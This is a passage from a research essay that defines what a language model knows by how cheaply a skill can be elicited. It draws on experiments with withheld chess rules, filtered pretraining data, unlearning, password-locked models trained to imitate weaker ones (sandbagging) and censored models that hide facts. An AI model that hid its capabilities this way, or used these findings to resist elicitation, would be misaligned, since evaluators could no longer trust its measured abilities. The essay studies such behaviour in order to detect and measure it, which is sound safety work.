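But even a small share of pretraining is a huge amount of data. One percent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text from random weights. One of these models reached their target, giving the right capital for a country with 20% probability, after about 1.67 billion tokens. The allowance of 150 billion tokens is 90 times that. A model of this size would count as knowing the capitals even if its developers had removed every mention of them from pretraining, because the allowance is enough to teach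 them to a model that starts from random weights. Even a threshold of 0.01% would allow 1.5 billion tokens, which is almost enough to reach the same target.

The denominator also grows with data unrelated to the skill. Suppose two models of the same size each need a billion tokens of fine-tuning before they can plan a chemical synthesis, and the threshold b is 0.05% of pretraining tokens. The threshold is then 500 million tokens for a model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens and 7.5 billion for one pretrained on 15 trillion. Under this definition, only the second model knows how to plan the synthesis, even if its extra 14 trillion tokens contained no chemistry.

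### Savings

The second denominator has a precedent in the study of human memory. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much work it took to learn them again. If the first learning took n₀ and the relearning took n, the *savings* are

$$1 - \frac{n}{n_0}$$

After a day he saved about a third of the work, and after a month about a fifth. The method can detect memory in a person who can't recall any syllables, so it suits knowledge that a model has but doesn't show.

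*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to language models. The researchers pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They call this amount the *effective data transferred*. In one example, a pretrained 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as one without pretraining that was trained on about a thousand times as much.

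When fine-tuning data was scarce, the amount transferred followed a simple law,

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}N^{\beta}$$

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The pretrained model's cost as a share of the cost from scratch is D_F/(D_F + D_T). For a model with 100 million parameters, the law gives 0.4% at a million characters and 2.6% at ten million. With b at 1%, the model therefore knows Python to the standard it reaches after a million characters but not to the higher standard it reaches after ten million. A relative threshold depends on δ as much as an absolute one does.

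The share can also exceed 100%. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models on a lot of Python, the pretrained ones ended up worse than those trained from scratch, as if pretraining had given them a bad starting point that further training couldn't undo.

### Withholding a skill and then returning it

Marosi and Antal provide the most direct test of this denominator, because they controlled what their models had learned. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and the loss scores every prediction. Marosi and Antal left the training text intact but omitted the loss at positions that require a particular skill. In chess, they omitted it for every move made while in check, about 7% of positions. Those moves still appeared in the models' input, but the models were never trained to predict them.

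They did the same for forced passes in the board game Othello, for the digits that close a ring in the text notation for molecules, and for several skills in web text, including subject-verb agreement. Later they restored the missing scores (the *targets*) and trained each model until it reached a set level. In chess, the model had to put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check. The *acquisition cost* is the number of tokens this took, divided by the number that a model of the same size needs when trained from random weights.

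Chess models that had never been trained on the targets learned the skill with 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch, measured from the point in each run where the model predicted other moves best. In one set of runs on three model sizes, this took between two and seven gradient steps.

The low cost makes sense given what the models could already do. A model with 64 million parameters put about half of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check. But when at least two legal replies were available, its top-ranked legal reply was the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a model trained on all the targets and 30% by chance. When the targets returned, the model quickly stopped ignoring the check, while its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. Training mainly taught it to respond to the check, since it could already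 pick out good replies.

The models could in principle have learned this from the replies they read but weren't scored on. To rule that out, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models still ranked the move that was played above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

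Another experiment shows that the returned targets needed to add little. Marosi and Antal took the weight change that the targets had caused at one point in a 64-million-parameter model's training and added it to later versions of that model, without further training. The change was 1.5% of the size of the weights, yet it raised the probability on legal moves to around 60% in every later version. It did not help a model that started from different random weights.

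One part of a skill can be easy to elicit even if the rest is not. A chess model that had never seen a check was given 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking is the only legal reply. Whether the model counts as knowing how to answer a check therefore depends on which checks the test includes.

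### How the cost falls as a model improves

A withheld skill gets cheaper to acquire as the model learns other things. Marosi and Antal relate the cost to how well a *fully trained* model of the same size would do at the same stage, where the stage is the loss on everything except the withheld skill. They measure performance in *logits*, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). If the fully trained model would exceed the target level by s logits, the acquisition cost of the untaught one is roughly

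$$10^{\,a - bs}$$

Here b is a slope, not the threshold. In chess, a is −0.53 and b is 1.12, so the cost is 30% when the fully trained model has just reached the target level, and each further logit divides it by about 13. In web text, the cost starts at 24% and each logit divides it by about 8. For molecules, it starts at 38% and each logit divides it by about 4. In Othello, the models learned the rule within about eight steps almost regardless of stage, which is too fast for such a fit.

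The elicitation cost falls smoothly through every possible threshold. By the chess formula, it drops below 10% of the cost of training once a fully trained model at the same stage would put about 70% of its probability on legal moves, and below 1% once that figure is about 85%. The untaught model doesn't change in any special way at either point.

A model's own score is a poor guide to which side of the threshold the model is on. Among models that still scored close to the bottom on the withheld skill, Marosi and Antal tested how often each measure correctly ranked two models by elicitation cost. The gap in logits ranked 85% of pairs correctly, while the model's score ranked only 53% correctly, barely better than chance.

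A model's size affects elicitation cost less than its stage of training does. For a given gap in logits, the cost roughly halved with each tenfold increase in parameters, across models from 9.7 million to 431 million. Larger models also tend to get further in training, which lowers the cost more. But when Marosi and Antal removed whole subjects (astronomy, Chinese and the programming language Rust) from the training text of models with 20 million to 300 million parameters, they found no trend with size. Eleven of the twelve models recovered half of the lost accuracy with 1.9% to 7.5% of the tokens on the subject that training from scratch needed.

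The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal withheld the targets for country capitals in two training runs and restored them at six points in each. From the three earliest points, neither model reached the target level within about 36% of the tokens needed from scratch. From the last three, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. With b at 10%, both models came to know the capitals late in training, although neither had yet trained on the withheld answers.

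### One percent under two ways of counting

The chess figures of 0.10% to 0.78% leave out 50 gradient steps of preparation. The saved models contained only weights, but the optimizer also relies on running averages of past gradients. Marosi and Antal spent 20 steps rebuilding those averages without changing the model, then 30 steps gradually raising the learning rate on ordinary targets. Including these steps raises the figures to between 3.1% and 7.5%. With b at 1%, the models therefore know how to answer a check only if the preparation is left out.

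The choice of from-scratch run can also reverse the verdict, because training with larger batches took more tokens. The table shows one chess model with 9.7 million parameters, which needed about 930,000 tokens after the targets returned. The usual batch was 64 sequences of moves.

| Tokens in the numerator | Batch size in the from-scratch run | Cost | Known at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the targets return | 64 | 0.8% | Yes |
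| The same, plus the 50 steps of preparation | 64 | 6.3% | No |
| After the targets return | 16 | 1.5% | No |
| After the targets return | 256 | 0.2% | Yes |

The last two rows have an easy remedy, which Marosi and Antal adopt. Both runs should use the same settings.

Whether to count the preparation steps is a harder choice, but a claim about what training taught the model should leave them out. They contained none of the withheld targets, so they can't have taught the skill directly, and a developer who had saved the optimizer's averages could have skipped some of them. Someone who has to pay for the computation should count them. The discrepancy is also partly due to the small scale of the experiments. Fifty steps are a large addition when learning from scratch takes only 118 million tokens, as it does for this model. For the capitals, where it takes about 1.65 billion, they would add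 only about 0.8 percentage points.

The choice of denominator also changes whether the model counts as knowing the capitals. From the last point in the first run, the model needed 29.9 million tokens. That is 1.8% of the tokens needed to learn the capitals from scratch, but 0.9% of the roughly 3.4 billion tokens the model had already trained on. At a threshold of 1%, the model therefore knows the capitals only if the denominator is pretraining. The denominators differ only by a factor of two here because these models had very short pretraining. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, they would differ by a factor of about 9,000.

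A small share of the training cost can also require a lot of labelling. About 7% of chess positions are in check, so the 930,000 tokens in the table include about 66,000 of the withheld answers. Knowing that this was under 1% of the cost of training from scratch would not help the vault's owner, whose staff can label perhaps 500 scenes.

### The permuted rule

A blank network is a strange baseline for a pretrained model. Suppose someone invents a country, writes a few hundred sentences about its capital, and fine-tunes a language model on them. The model soon answers newly phrased questions about the capital correctly. A blank network would first have to learn English, which takes many millions of tokens, so the pretrained model's acquisition cost is far below 1% of the blank network's. A 1% threshold would therefore imply that the model knew the capital before fine-tuning, even though the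 country was invented.

Ebbinghaus avoided this problem without having to think about it, because he was already a literate adult with practice at memorizing when he first learned a list. Both of his measurements came from the same experienced learner, so the savings could reflect only what he remembered of the list.

Marosi and Antal's control restores this feature. They applied a fixed shuffle to the labels of the chess moves, so that each real reply to a check was always replaced by the same other move. The *permuted rule* is just as predictable as the real one, and blank networks needed the same number of tokens for both to within 6%. But no pretrained model can have learned the permuted rule from the rest of the games. From the same six starting points, at two model sizes, the permuted rule took between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens as the real one.

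A separate set of runs on a 9.7-million-parameter model shows how the two costs change during training. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Tokens of training before the targets return | Cost of the real rule | Permuted rule relative to the real one | Cost of the permuted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 24% | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 145 million | 10.6% | 2.5 times | 27% |
| 619 million | 0.8% | 12.7 times | 10% |

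Between the first row and the last, the elicitation cost fell by a factor of about 30 for the real rule and nearly four for the permuted rule. The drop for the permuted rule can't come from knowledge of that rule, so it shows that learning speed can change during one model's training, as well as between models of different sizes. The remaining factor of about eight is specific to the real rule and better measures what the model had learned about answering checks.

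A sensible threshold relative to learning from scratch must therefore be lower than the cost of the control. With b at 15%, the model in the last row would count as knowing a shuffle that Marosi and Antal had just made up. The cost of the control also falls as the model improves, so a share that is safe for one model may be too high for its successor. Dividing by the cost of the control, as with the invented couples, avoids this problem. The cost of the real rule is then 63%, 40% and 8% of the cost of the permuted one in the three rows.

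The control is partly familiar to the model, because a model that can work out the real reply needs to learn only the shuffle. The permuted rule therefore probably takes less training to learn than an entirely unfamiliar one would, so these percentages may understate how much the model knew.

The control worked for facts too. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Marosi and Antal assigned each country another country's capital. Starting from the last point in training, the model needed 12 times as many tokens for the false capitals as for the true ones, compared with 1.3 times when starting from random weights. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the real capitals from text in which their names still counted towards the loss.

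It also helps with the 50 steps of preparation. Counting them for both rules in the last row of the table brings the costs to about 6% and 16% and reduces the ratio between them from 12.7 to about 2.5. The preparation has nothing to do with either rule, yet including it hides most of the difference between them, which is another reason to leave it out when the question is what the model knows.

### Never taught, or taught and then removed

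Marosi and Antal also tested whether elicitation cost can reveal that a chess model once had a skill it no longer shows. They took models that had learned to answer checks and removed the skill, either by training them without the targets until they forgot it or by *unlearning*, which is further training designed to suppress a skill. They compared each one with a model that had never received the targets, counting tokens from the point where both put the same probability on legal moves. The models that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target level.

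The gap was more striking when they returned only a tenth of the targets. Models with the skill removed were already at the target level or reached it in 51 of 52 cases, while untaught models reached it in 5 of 13. After one kind of unlearning, the models needed no targets at all. They went back to favouring legal escapes over unsafe moves within 12 steps of ordinary training on other positions, while the untaught models hardly changed.

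For molecules, the untaught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens. For web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, but the removal methods hadn't reduced subject–verb agreement to the untaught level, so the models didn't start out equally bad at it.

These results support the cost-based definition as a whole, but they give less support to a threshold of 1%. Late in training, the elicitation cost for the untaught chess models is also below 1%, so the threshold puts them in the same class as models that once had the skill in full. A threshold low enough to separate the two groups would be well within the range where the batch size and a few gradient steps can change the result.

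### Subjects filtered out of pretraining

Developers who remove text about dangerous subjects from a model's pretraining data want to know how easily someone could teach the model what was left out.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text after filtering out either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens. The largest models scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them gave bullying and social media as causes. The model with the strictest filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation.

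Marosi and Antal report that fine-tuning on medical papers made the filtered models as good as unfiltered ones at predicting such text. The fine-tuning took less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, and this share was smaller for larger models. If b is set at 1% of pretraining, a filtered model therefore counts as knowing medicine, even if it attributes botulism to social media.

The filter's effect therefore gets larger with size by one measure and easier to undo by another. Marosi and Antal can explain both. In their chess models, the odds of a legal escape after training on a fraction f of the targets lie on a straight line between the odds with none and the odds with all:

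$$\mathrm{odds}(f) = f \cdot \mathrm{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot\mathrm{odds}(0)$$

As training went on, the odds grew fivefold with all the targets but only one and a half times with none, so the untaught model fell further behind. The same progress lowered the cost of acquiring the missing skill. The untaught model would therefore appear to know less and less compared with its fully trained counterpart if knowledge were measured by performance, but more and more if it were measured by cost.

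The straight line also shows why a leaky filter achieves little. If the odds are 50 to 1 with all the targets and 0.7 to 1 with none, a model that keeps a tenth of them has odds of about 5.6 to 1, so it already chooses a legal escape 85% of the time.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result with larger models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, and the models were substantially resistant. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid one such safeguard but didn't improve the filtered models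 at all. This fits the difference between removed and untaught skills in chess.

Those 300 million tokens are only 0.055% of pretraining. A threshold of 1% would allow 5.5 billion, so the experiment can't show that the filtered models lack the knowledge by that standard. O'Brien and colleagues used a smaller share of pretraining than the 0.2% ceiling for the medical models, but more tokens. The largest medical model probably trained on about 36 billion tokens, at the usual ratio of 20 per parameter, and 0.2% of that is 72 million.

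Marosi and Antal contrast the 0.055% with their own result for Rust. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text with 97% of the Rust removed, then continued training it on unfiltered text for up to 13% as many tokens as it had already seen. Rust makes up only about 0.2% of unfiltered text, so the model trained on roughly 1.1 million tokens of it in this stage. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning text was all on the subject and contained more than 250 times as much relevant material. So the amount of relevant text doesn't explain why their models resisted relearning and the Rust model recovered. A more likely reason is that Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages, whereas a model can learn specialized facts about viruses only from text about viruses.

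How quickly the Rust model recovered also depended on the test. It regained half of its lost accuracy at predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens needed from scratch, and nine-tenths with 13%. Its ability to write programs came back later. When the unfiltered text returned, 18% of its programs compiled, against 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text throughout. After 126 million tokens the figure was only 20%, although the model had by then regained more than three-quarters of its lost accuracy on terms. The figure reached 37% after 500 million tokens.

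Even the 2.1% excludes about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter had let through. If those are included, the filtered model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had when it reached the same accuracy. The 2.1% is still the relevant figure for a claim about what the model knew when the Rust was reintroduced, because whatever it had learned from the leaked tokens was already part of its knowledge.

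### When nobody can train from scratch

Hardly anyone can measure the second denominator for a large model. Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter runs stopped before 4 billion tokens. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and no developer will repeat that to find out how much training an untrained copy needs to learn one skill. There are several substitutes, but each has a weakness.

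One is to calculate the cost from a scaling law. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula for the loss after p tokens of pretraining and f examples of fine-tuning,

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

in which A is the part of the error that pretraining can reduce, G is the part it can't, and E is the loss that remains however much data the model gets. (The formula counts p from 1, so that a model without pretraining has p = 1.) Setting the losses with and without pretraining equal gives the ratio of examples needed:

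$$\frac{f_{\text{pretrained}}}{f_{\text{scratch}}} = \left(\frac{G + A\,p^{-\alpha}}{G + A}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If pretraining halves the term in brackets and β is 0.2, the pretrained model needs about 3% as many examples. This ratio is the same for every target loss, whereas in the law of Hernandez and colleagues it rises as the target gets harder. A relative threshold would therefore need a stated δ under their law but not under this formula. Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python and could not find a good formula for their models trained from scratch, so applying either law to a new skill is a guess until someone checks it.

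Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted medical loss against computation. From this plot, rather than a general law, they read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered one. This method works well within the range of the models they trained but becomes less reliable beyond it.

Small models can also be used to estimate this percentage for large ones. Marosi and Antal used results from subjects removed in models of up to 300 million parameters to predict that a 7-billion-parameter model would recover half of its lost accuracy with 1.9% to 11.9% of the tokens needed from scratch. The measured figure for Rust, 2.1%, falls inside that range, but the prediction could not have determined which side of a threshold within that range the model would fall on.

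A fourth option is to do only part of the from-scratch run. The elicitation cost is below 1% of the from-scratch cost if a blank network still fails after training on a hundred times as many tokens as elicitation took. If 1,000 examples of 1,500 tokens elicit a skill from the trillion-parameter model, the blank copy has to train on only 150 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of pretraining. The test takes little compute but is far too easy to pass. No network learns much English from 150 million tokens, so the blank copy would fail at almost anything expressed in English, including naming the capital of the invented country.

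The permuted rule is the best of the substitutes. It requires no blank network, so the compute it needs depends on the size of the fine-tuning runs instead of the size of pretraining. A company that wants to know whether its largest model already understood a subject before fine-tuning would need a second fine-tuning run with the labels consistently shuffled, which may take more than ten times as many tokens as the first. The rule only works for skills whose answers someone can shuffle without making them harder to learn. This is simple for chess moves and capitals, but nobody has shown how to do it for an essay or a long proof.

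## Which facts change status, and what the choice should depend on

To see how much depends on the choice of unit and threshold, we can apply all of them to one model. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters, and an experimenter tests it on six kinds of fact:

- *Capitals.* The model names capitals correctly in ordinary sentences, but not in the one-word form that the test accepts.
- *Endgames.* It can work out who wins a chess endgame, but only by writing about 20,000 tokens of analysis.
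- *Security flaws.* It relies on flaws in code to predict how software will behave, but only experts can label the flaws.
- *Drug interactions.* It learned in pretraining which drugs are dangerous together, and its developers later trained it to stop giving this information.
- *The withheld language.* Its developers filtered one programming language out of the pretraining data but left in several similar ones.
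- *Door codes.* A company gave each of its 500 employees a random three-digit code, and none of the codes appears in the training data.

All the costs in the table are invented. Each is the least amount needed to get the model to 90% accuracy on 1,000 test questions. The computation figures include applying a procedure and answering the questions, but not finding the procedure. The bit counts leave out the program's script. Costs above the fixed threshold in the last row are in bold, and those facts don't count as known in that unit.

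| Fact | Labels | Human hours | Operations | Trained parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 5 | 0.1 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 | 50 |
| Endgames | 20 | 1 | **3 × 10¹⁸** | 20 | 200 |
| Security flaws | 60 | **600** | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 300 | 4,000 |
| Drug interactions | 150 | 5 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 100 | 1,500 |
| Withheld language | **3,000** | 10 | **4 × 10¹⁸** | **5,000** | **60,000** |
| Door codes | 450 | 2 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | **2,250** | 4,500 |
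| Fixed threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Only the capitals and the drug interactions count as known in every unit. The endgames fail on computation because the model has to write a long analysis of each position, though they would pass if the test had 100 positions instead of 1,000. The security flaws fail on human hours because each label takes an expert ten hours. The withheld language passes only on human hours, because many programs in it already exist and only need to be collected.

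The results for the last two facts are the wrong way round. The model has no information about the door codes, yet they count as known in four of the five units, while the language counts as known in only one. The codes have a low elicitation cost because the list is short. At about 10 bits each, all 450 take about 4,500 bits. Their elicitation cost is also lower than the language's in every unit, so they count as known under any threshold that is high enough to include the language.

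A rule about permitted procedures solves this problem. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask for a professional translation from French but can't include a French–English dictionary.

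Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied a similar rule to fine-tuning. After unlearning, they trained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the facts they were tested on. The drug interactions could pass such a test, but the door codes would fail it no matter how much training was allowed, because half of a random list reveals nothing about the other half.

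The next table leaves that rule out to show the effect of thresholds alone. Costs are measured in labels. Suppose the experimenter chose a threshold of 1,000 labels for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model in the table is ten times as large, so a threshold that shrinks in inverse proportion to size is 100 labels, and one that grows in proportion is 10,000. Suppose also that a blank copy of the model would need at least a million examples to learn any of the six facts, mostly because it would first have to learn English. A threshold of one percent of that number is then at least 10,000. The control for each fact is an equally complex counterpart that is new to the model, such as a second random list of codes or a board game with invented rules.

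| Fact | Fixed (1,000) | Shrinking (100) | Growing (10,000) | 1% of learning from scratch | Cost as a share of the control's | Known at 10% of the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3% | Yes |
| Endgames | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1% | Yes |
| Security flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5% | Yes |
| Drug interactions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5% | Yes |
| Withheld language | No | No | Yes | Yes | 15% | No |
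| Door codes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 100% | No |

Under the shrinking threshold, the drug interactions don't count as known, although the model learned them and still has most of what it needs to state them. Under the growing threshold or the share of learning from scratch, everything counts as known, including the codes, as it would under a threshold of 1% of pretraining. Only the comparison with a control counts the drug interactions as known but not the codes. Whether the withheld language counts as known depends on the exact share, and at 20% it would.

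### Calibrating on hidden skills

Researchers can measure thresholds instead of inventing them by studying models that they know have a skill because they hid it there. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned language models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the skill without the password.

For programming, mathematics and finding mistakes in code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer contains more information than the letter of the correct option and is harder to memorize.

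If the labels are single letters, a threshold below a few hundred labels would therefore exclude skills that the models certainly had. The threshold also has to stay below the number needed to teach something new, and in the invented example 450 labels are enough to teach the door codes. That leaves almost no room for a single threshold that suits every kind of fact, so each kind needs its own calibration.

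The quality of the demonstrations also limits elicitation. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations did better than that model but stayed below their own hidden level, no matter how many demonstrations they received. This matters for facts like the security flaws, where good demonstrations may be unavailable. Reinforcement learning can sometimes replace good demonstrations if someone can recognize a right answer. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a right answer to reward.

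Planted skills may be easier to recover than natural ones for three reasons. Fine-tuning may hide a skill only superficially. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to numbers, with half of the 32 functions locked from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning. The planted skill may also be unusually prominent, because the researchers trained the model to perform the task well whenever it saw the password. Finally, even the weak answers imitated good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

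*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes an extreme case of planted content that is easy to elicit. A model trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 started writing about PRISM-4 when given only the words "Imagine a world".

Opinions differ on what planted skills can tell us about natural ones. *three types of model organism* classes password-locked models as worst cases, which researchers build hoping to make the problem harder than the real one. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that such planted behaviours might be "shallow". A threshold calibrated on planted skills is high enough for natural skills if the planted ones are worst cases, but too low if they are shallow. The extra data needed for models locked from scratch supports the view that planted skills are shallow, though only in a toy task.

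How researchers hide the skill also matters. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) combined a password with further training that disrupts the model's internal representations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models resisted prompting on programming tasks but not fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) partly recovered the skill in models of both kinds by writing the beginning of the answer. When Finke and colleagues hid one skill in the same model in several ways, two steps of training recovered between 8% and 61% of the hidden answers, depending on the method.

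Some models hide knowledge that no researcher planted. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Over ten answers to each question, one Qwen3 model gave 26% of the relevant facts before fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, and 73% after. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the elicitation cost is zero if measured in labels on the censored subjects. The other 27% can't be classified as known or unknown, because the list of facts came from another company's model and Qwen3 may never have learned them.

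This is more realistic than a password, but here too the developers had trained the model to hide something it could already put into words. Nothing in the vault predictor's training required it to describe tampering in words, so we can't tell from either kind of model how much effort it would take to elicit its knowledge of tampering.

### When removal makes a fact expensive

The cost of eliciting facts that developers want a model to lack also depends on when the developers act. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on web text with medical documents filtered out. For some models, they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. The table shows how many million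 tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering and suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With a fixed threshold of a million tokens, the two smaller suppressed models count as knowing how to predict medical text and the two larger ones don't, which reverses the usual trend with size. With a threshold of 0.1% of pretraining, all the models count as knowing it, because even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

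The largest suppressed model needs 20 times as many tokens as a filtered model of the same size. Some of that gap may reflect medical knowledge that the filtered model learned from the remaining text. The rest may be resistance to learning, which a cost-based definition doesn't distinguish from ignorance. A low elicitation cost is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than a high cost is of ignorance.

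Other work suggests that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered removed facts by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states. The vector came from other data, so it didn't contain the facts, although the researchers tuned its strength on them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that a measure of how accessible removed knowledge is inside a model can forecast how many fine-tuning steps the model needs to regain it. Higher scores went with fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). But the measure couldn't certify that any single fact was gone, so it is little help in deciding the status of one drug interaction.

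### Hidden facts, dishonesty and training

The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. The vault's owner would rather overestimate what a predictor knows than miss a theft, so the proposal for L-knowledge accepts counting too many facts as known. Someone who wants to call a model dishonest has to avoid overcounting, because it would count honest mistakes as lies.

Calibration can turn this preference into a specific threshold. Suppose an experimenter measures how many labels certain models need to perform many skills they already have and many they lack. Suppose a threshold of 200 labels would miss 30% of the skills the models have and wrongly count 1% of the absent ones as known, while a threshold of 2,000 would miss 1% and wrongly count 40%. The vault's owner should then choose 2,000, and someone alleging dishonesty should choose 200.

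Overcounting does the owner little harm if it only makes her more suspicious. But if she uses the definition to test reporters, a lenient definition will fail every reporter that can't supply something like the door codes, even though the predictor never had them. She should lower the threshold given evidence that lenient definitions reject every usable reporter, and raise it given evidence that reporters which pass a strict test still miss real tampering.

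An accusation of dishonesty also restricts the unit of cost to computation per answer, with no further training. A model can only be blamed for withholding an answer it could have given with the resources it had at the time. If a user allows it ten tokens, a wrong answer about an endgame that takes 20,000 tokens to work out isn't a lie.

Even that may not be strict enough. The L-knowledge proposal also sketches a narrower notion, in which a system has to know what it knows. Someone who sincerely believes that water is made of tiny demons might still make all the same predictions as an ordinary chemist. In some sense she knows the chemistry, but she isn't lying when she talks about demons. The proposal doesn't define this notion formally.

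Casademunt and colleagues provide roughly the right kind of evidence. They showed censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. Without any training, the models judged this nearly as well as an uncensored model, which suggests they had the information to recognize their falsehoods. Direct questions worked less well. When asked whether its last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. If models regularly failed to recognize their own false answers in any form of the test, the case for calling them dishonest would be much weaker. But a test would be too strict if it cleared a model of dishonesty when the model's written reasoning had given the right answer just before the false one.

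For a claim that fine-tuning taught a model something new, neither mistake is clearly worse. The comparison with a control is the best choice for this claim because it estimates how much of the required information the model lacked.

### Is an implied skill already known?

People who agree about the purpose can still disagree about the withheld language, which the model could largely work out from similar ones. Someone trying to remove knowledge has a good reason to count it as known. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) distinguishes ordinary unlearning, which stops a model from recalling a fact directly, from deep unlearning, after which nobody can infer the fact from what the model still knows. By the deeper standard, a skill hasn't been removed if it can still be worked out from the remaining knowledge.

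The chess experiments of Marosi and Antal give this view some support. They tested models trained only on games without checks, using pairs of positions with the same two possible moves, where one move was legal in the first position and the other in the second. A model that ranked the two moves the same way everywhere would never get both positions right. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest in 78%. Fully trained models did so in 93% to 97%. The models trained without checks therefore adjusted their choices to a rule they had never seen applied to a check.

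The model's developers never taught it to answer a check, but it may have learned much of how to do so from closely related positions. Those positions taught it a good deal about keeping the king safe, because a player who isn't in check must still avoid moves that expose the king. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on them, their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions instead reduced the estimate by 33% or 19%.

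Molecules are a harder case. A model trained without the digits that close rings gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004. After two training steps with the digits restored, the probability was 0.36. Measured by elicitation cost, the model was very close to having the skill before those steps. Under ARC's use-based criterion, it is hard to say the model had the skill at all, because it almost never predicted the digit when one was needed.

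Training on part of a skill helps test the two views. If the whole skill is already there, training on one part should bring out the rest, as it did for the removed facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment. This didn't happen with the chess model that had never seen a check. Training it on replies to knight checks did not help in positions where the only legal reply is to block, while training on the same number of blocking replies raised the probability of a legal move in those positions to 89%. On this evidence, the untaught model knew how to choose among replies to a check but had not learned the whole rule. If later experiments with other skills found that training on one part usually restores the rest, that would favour counting implied skills as known.

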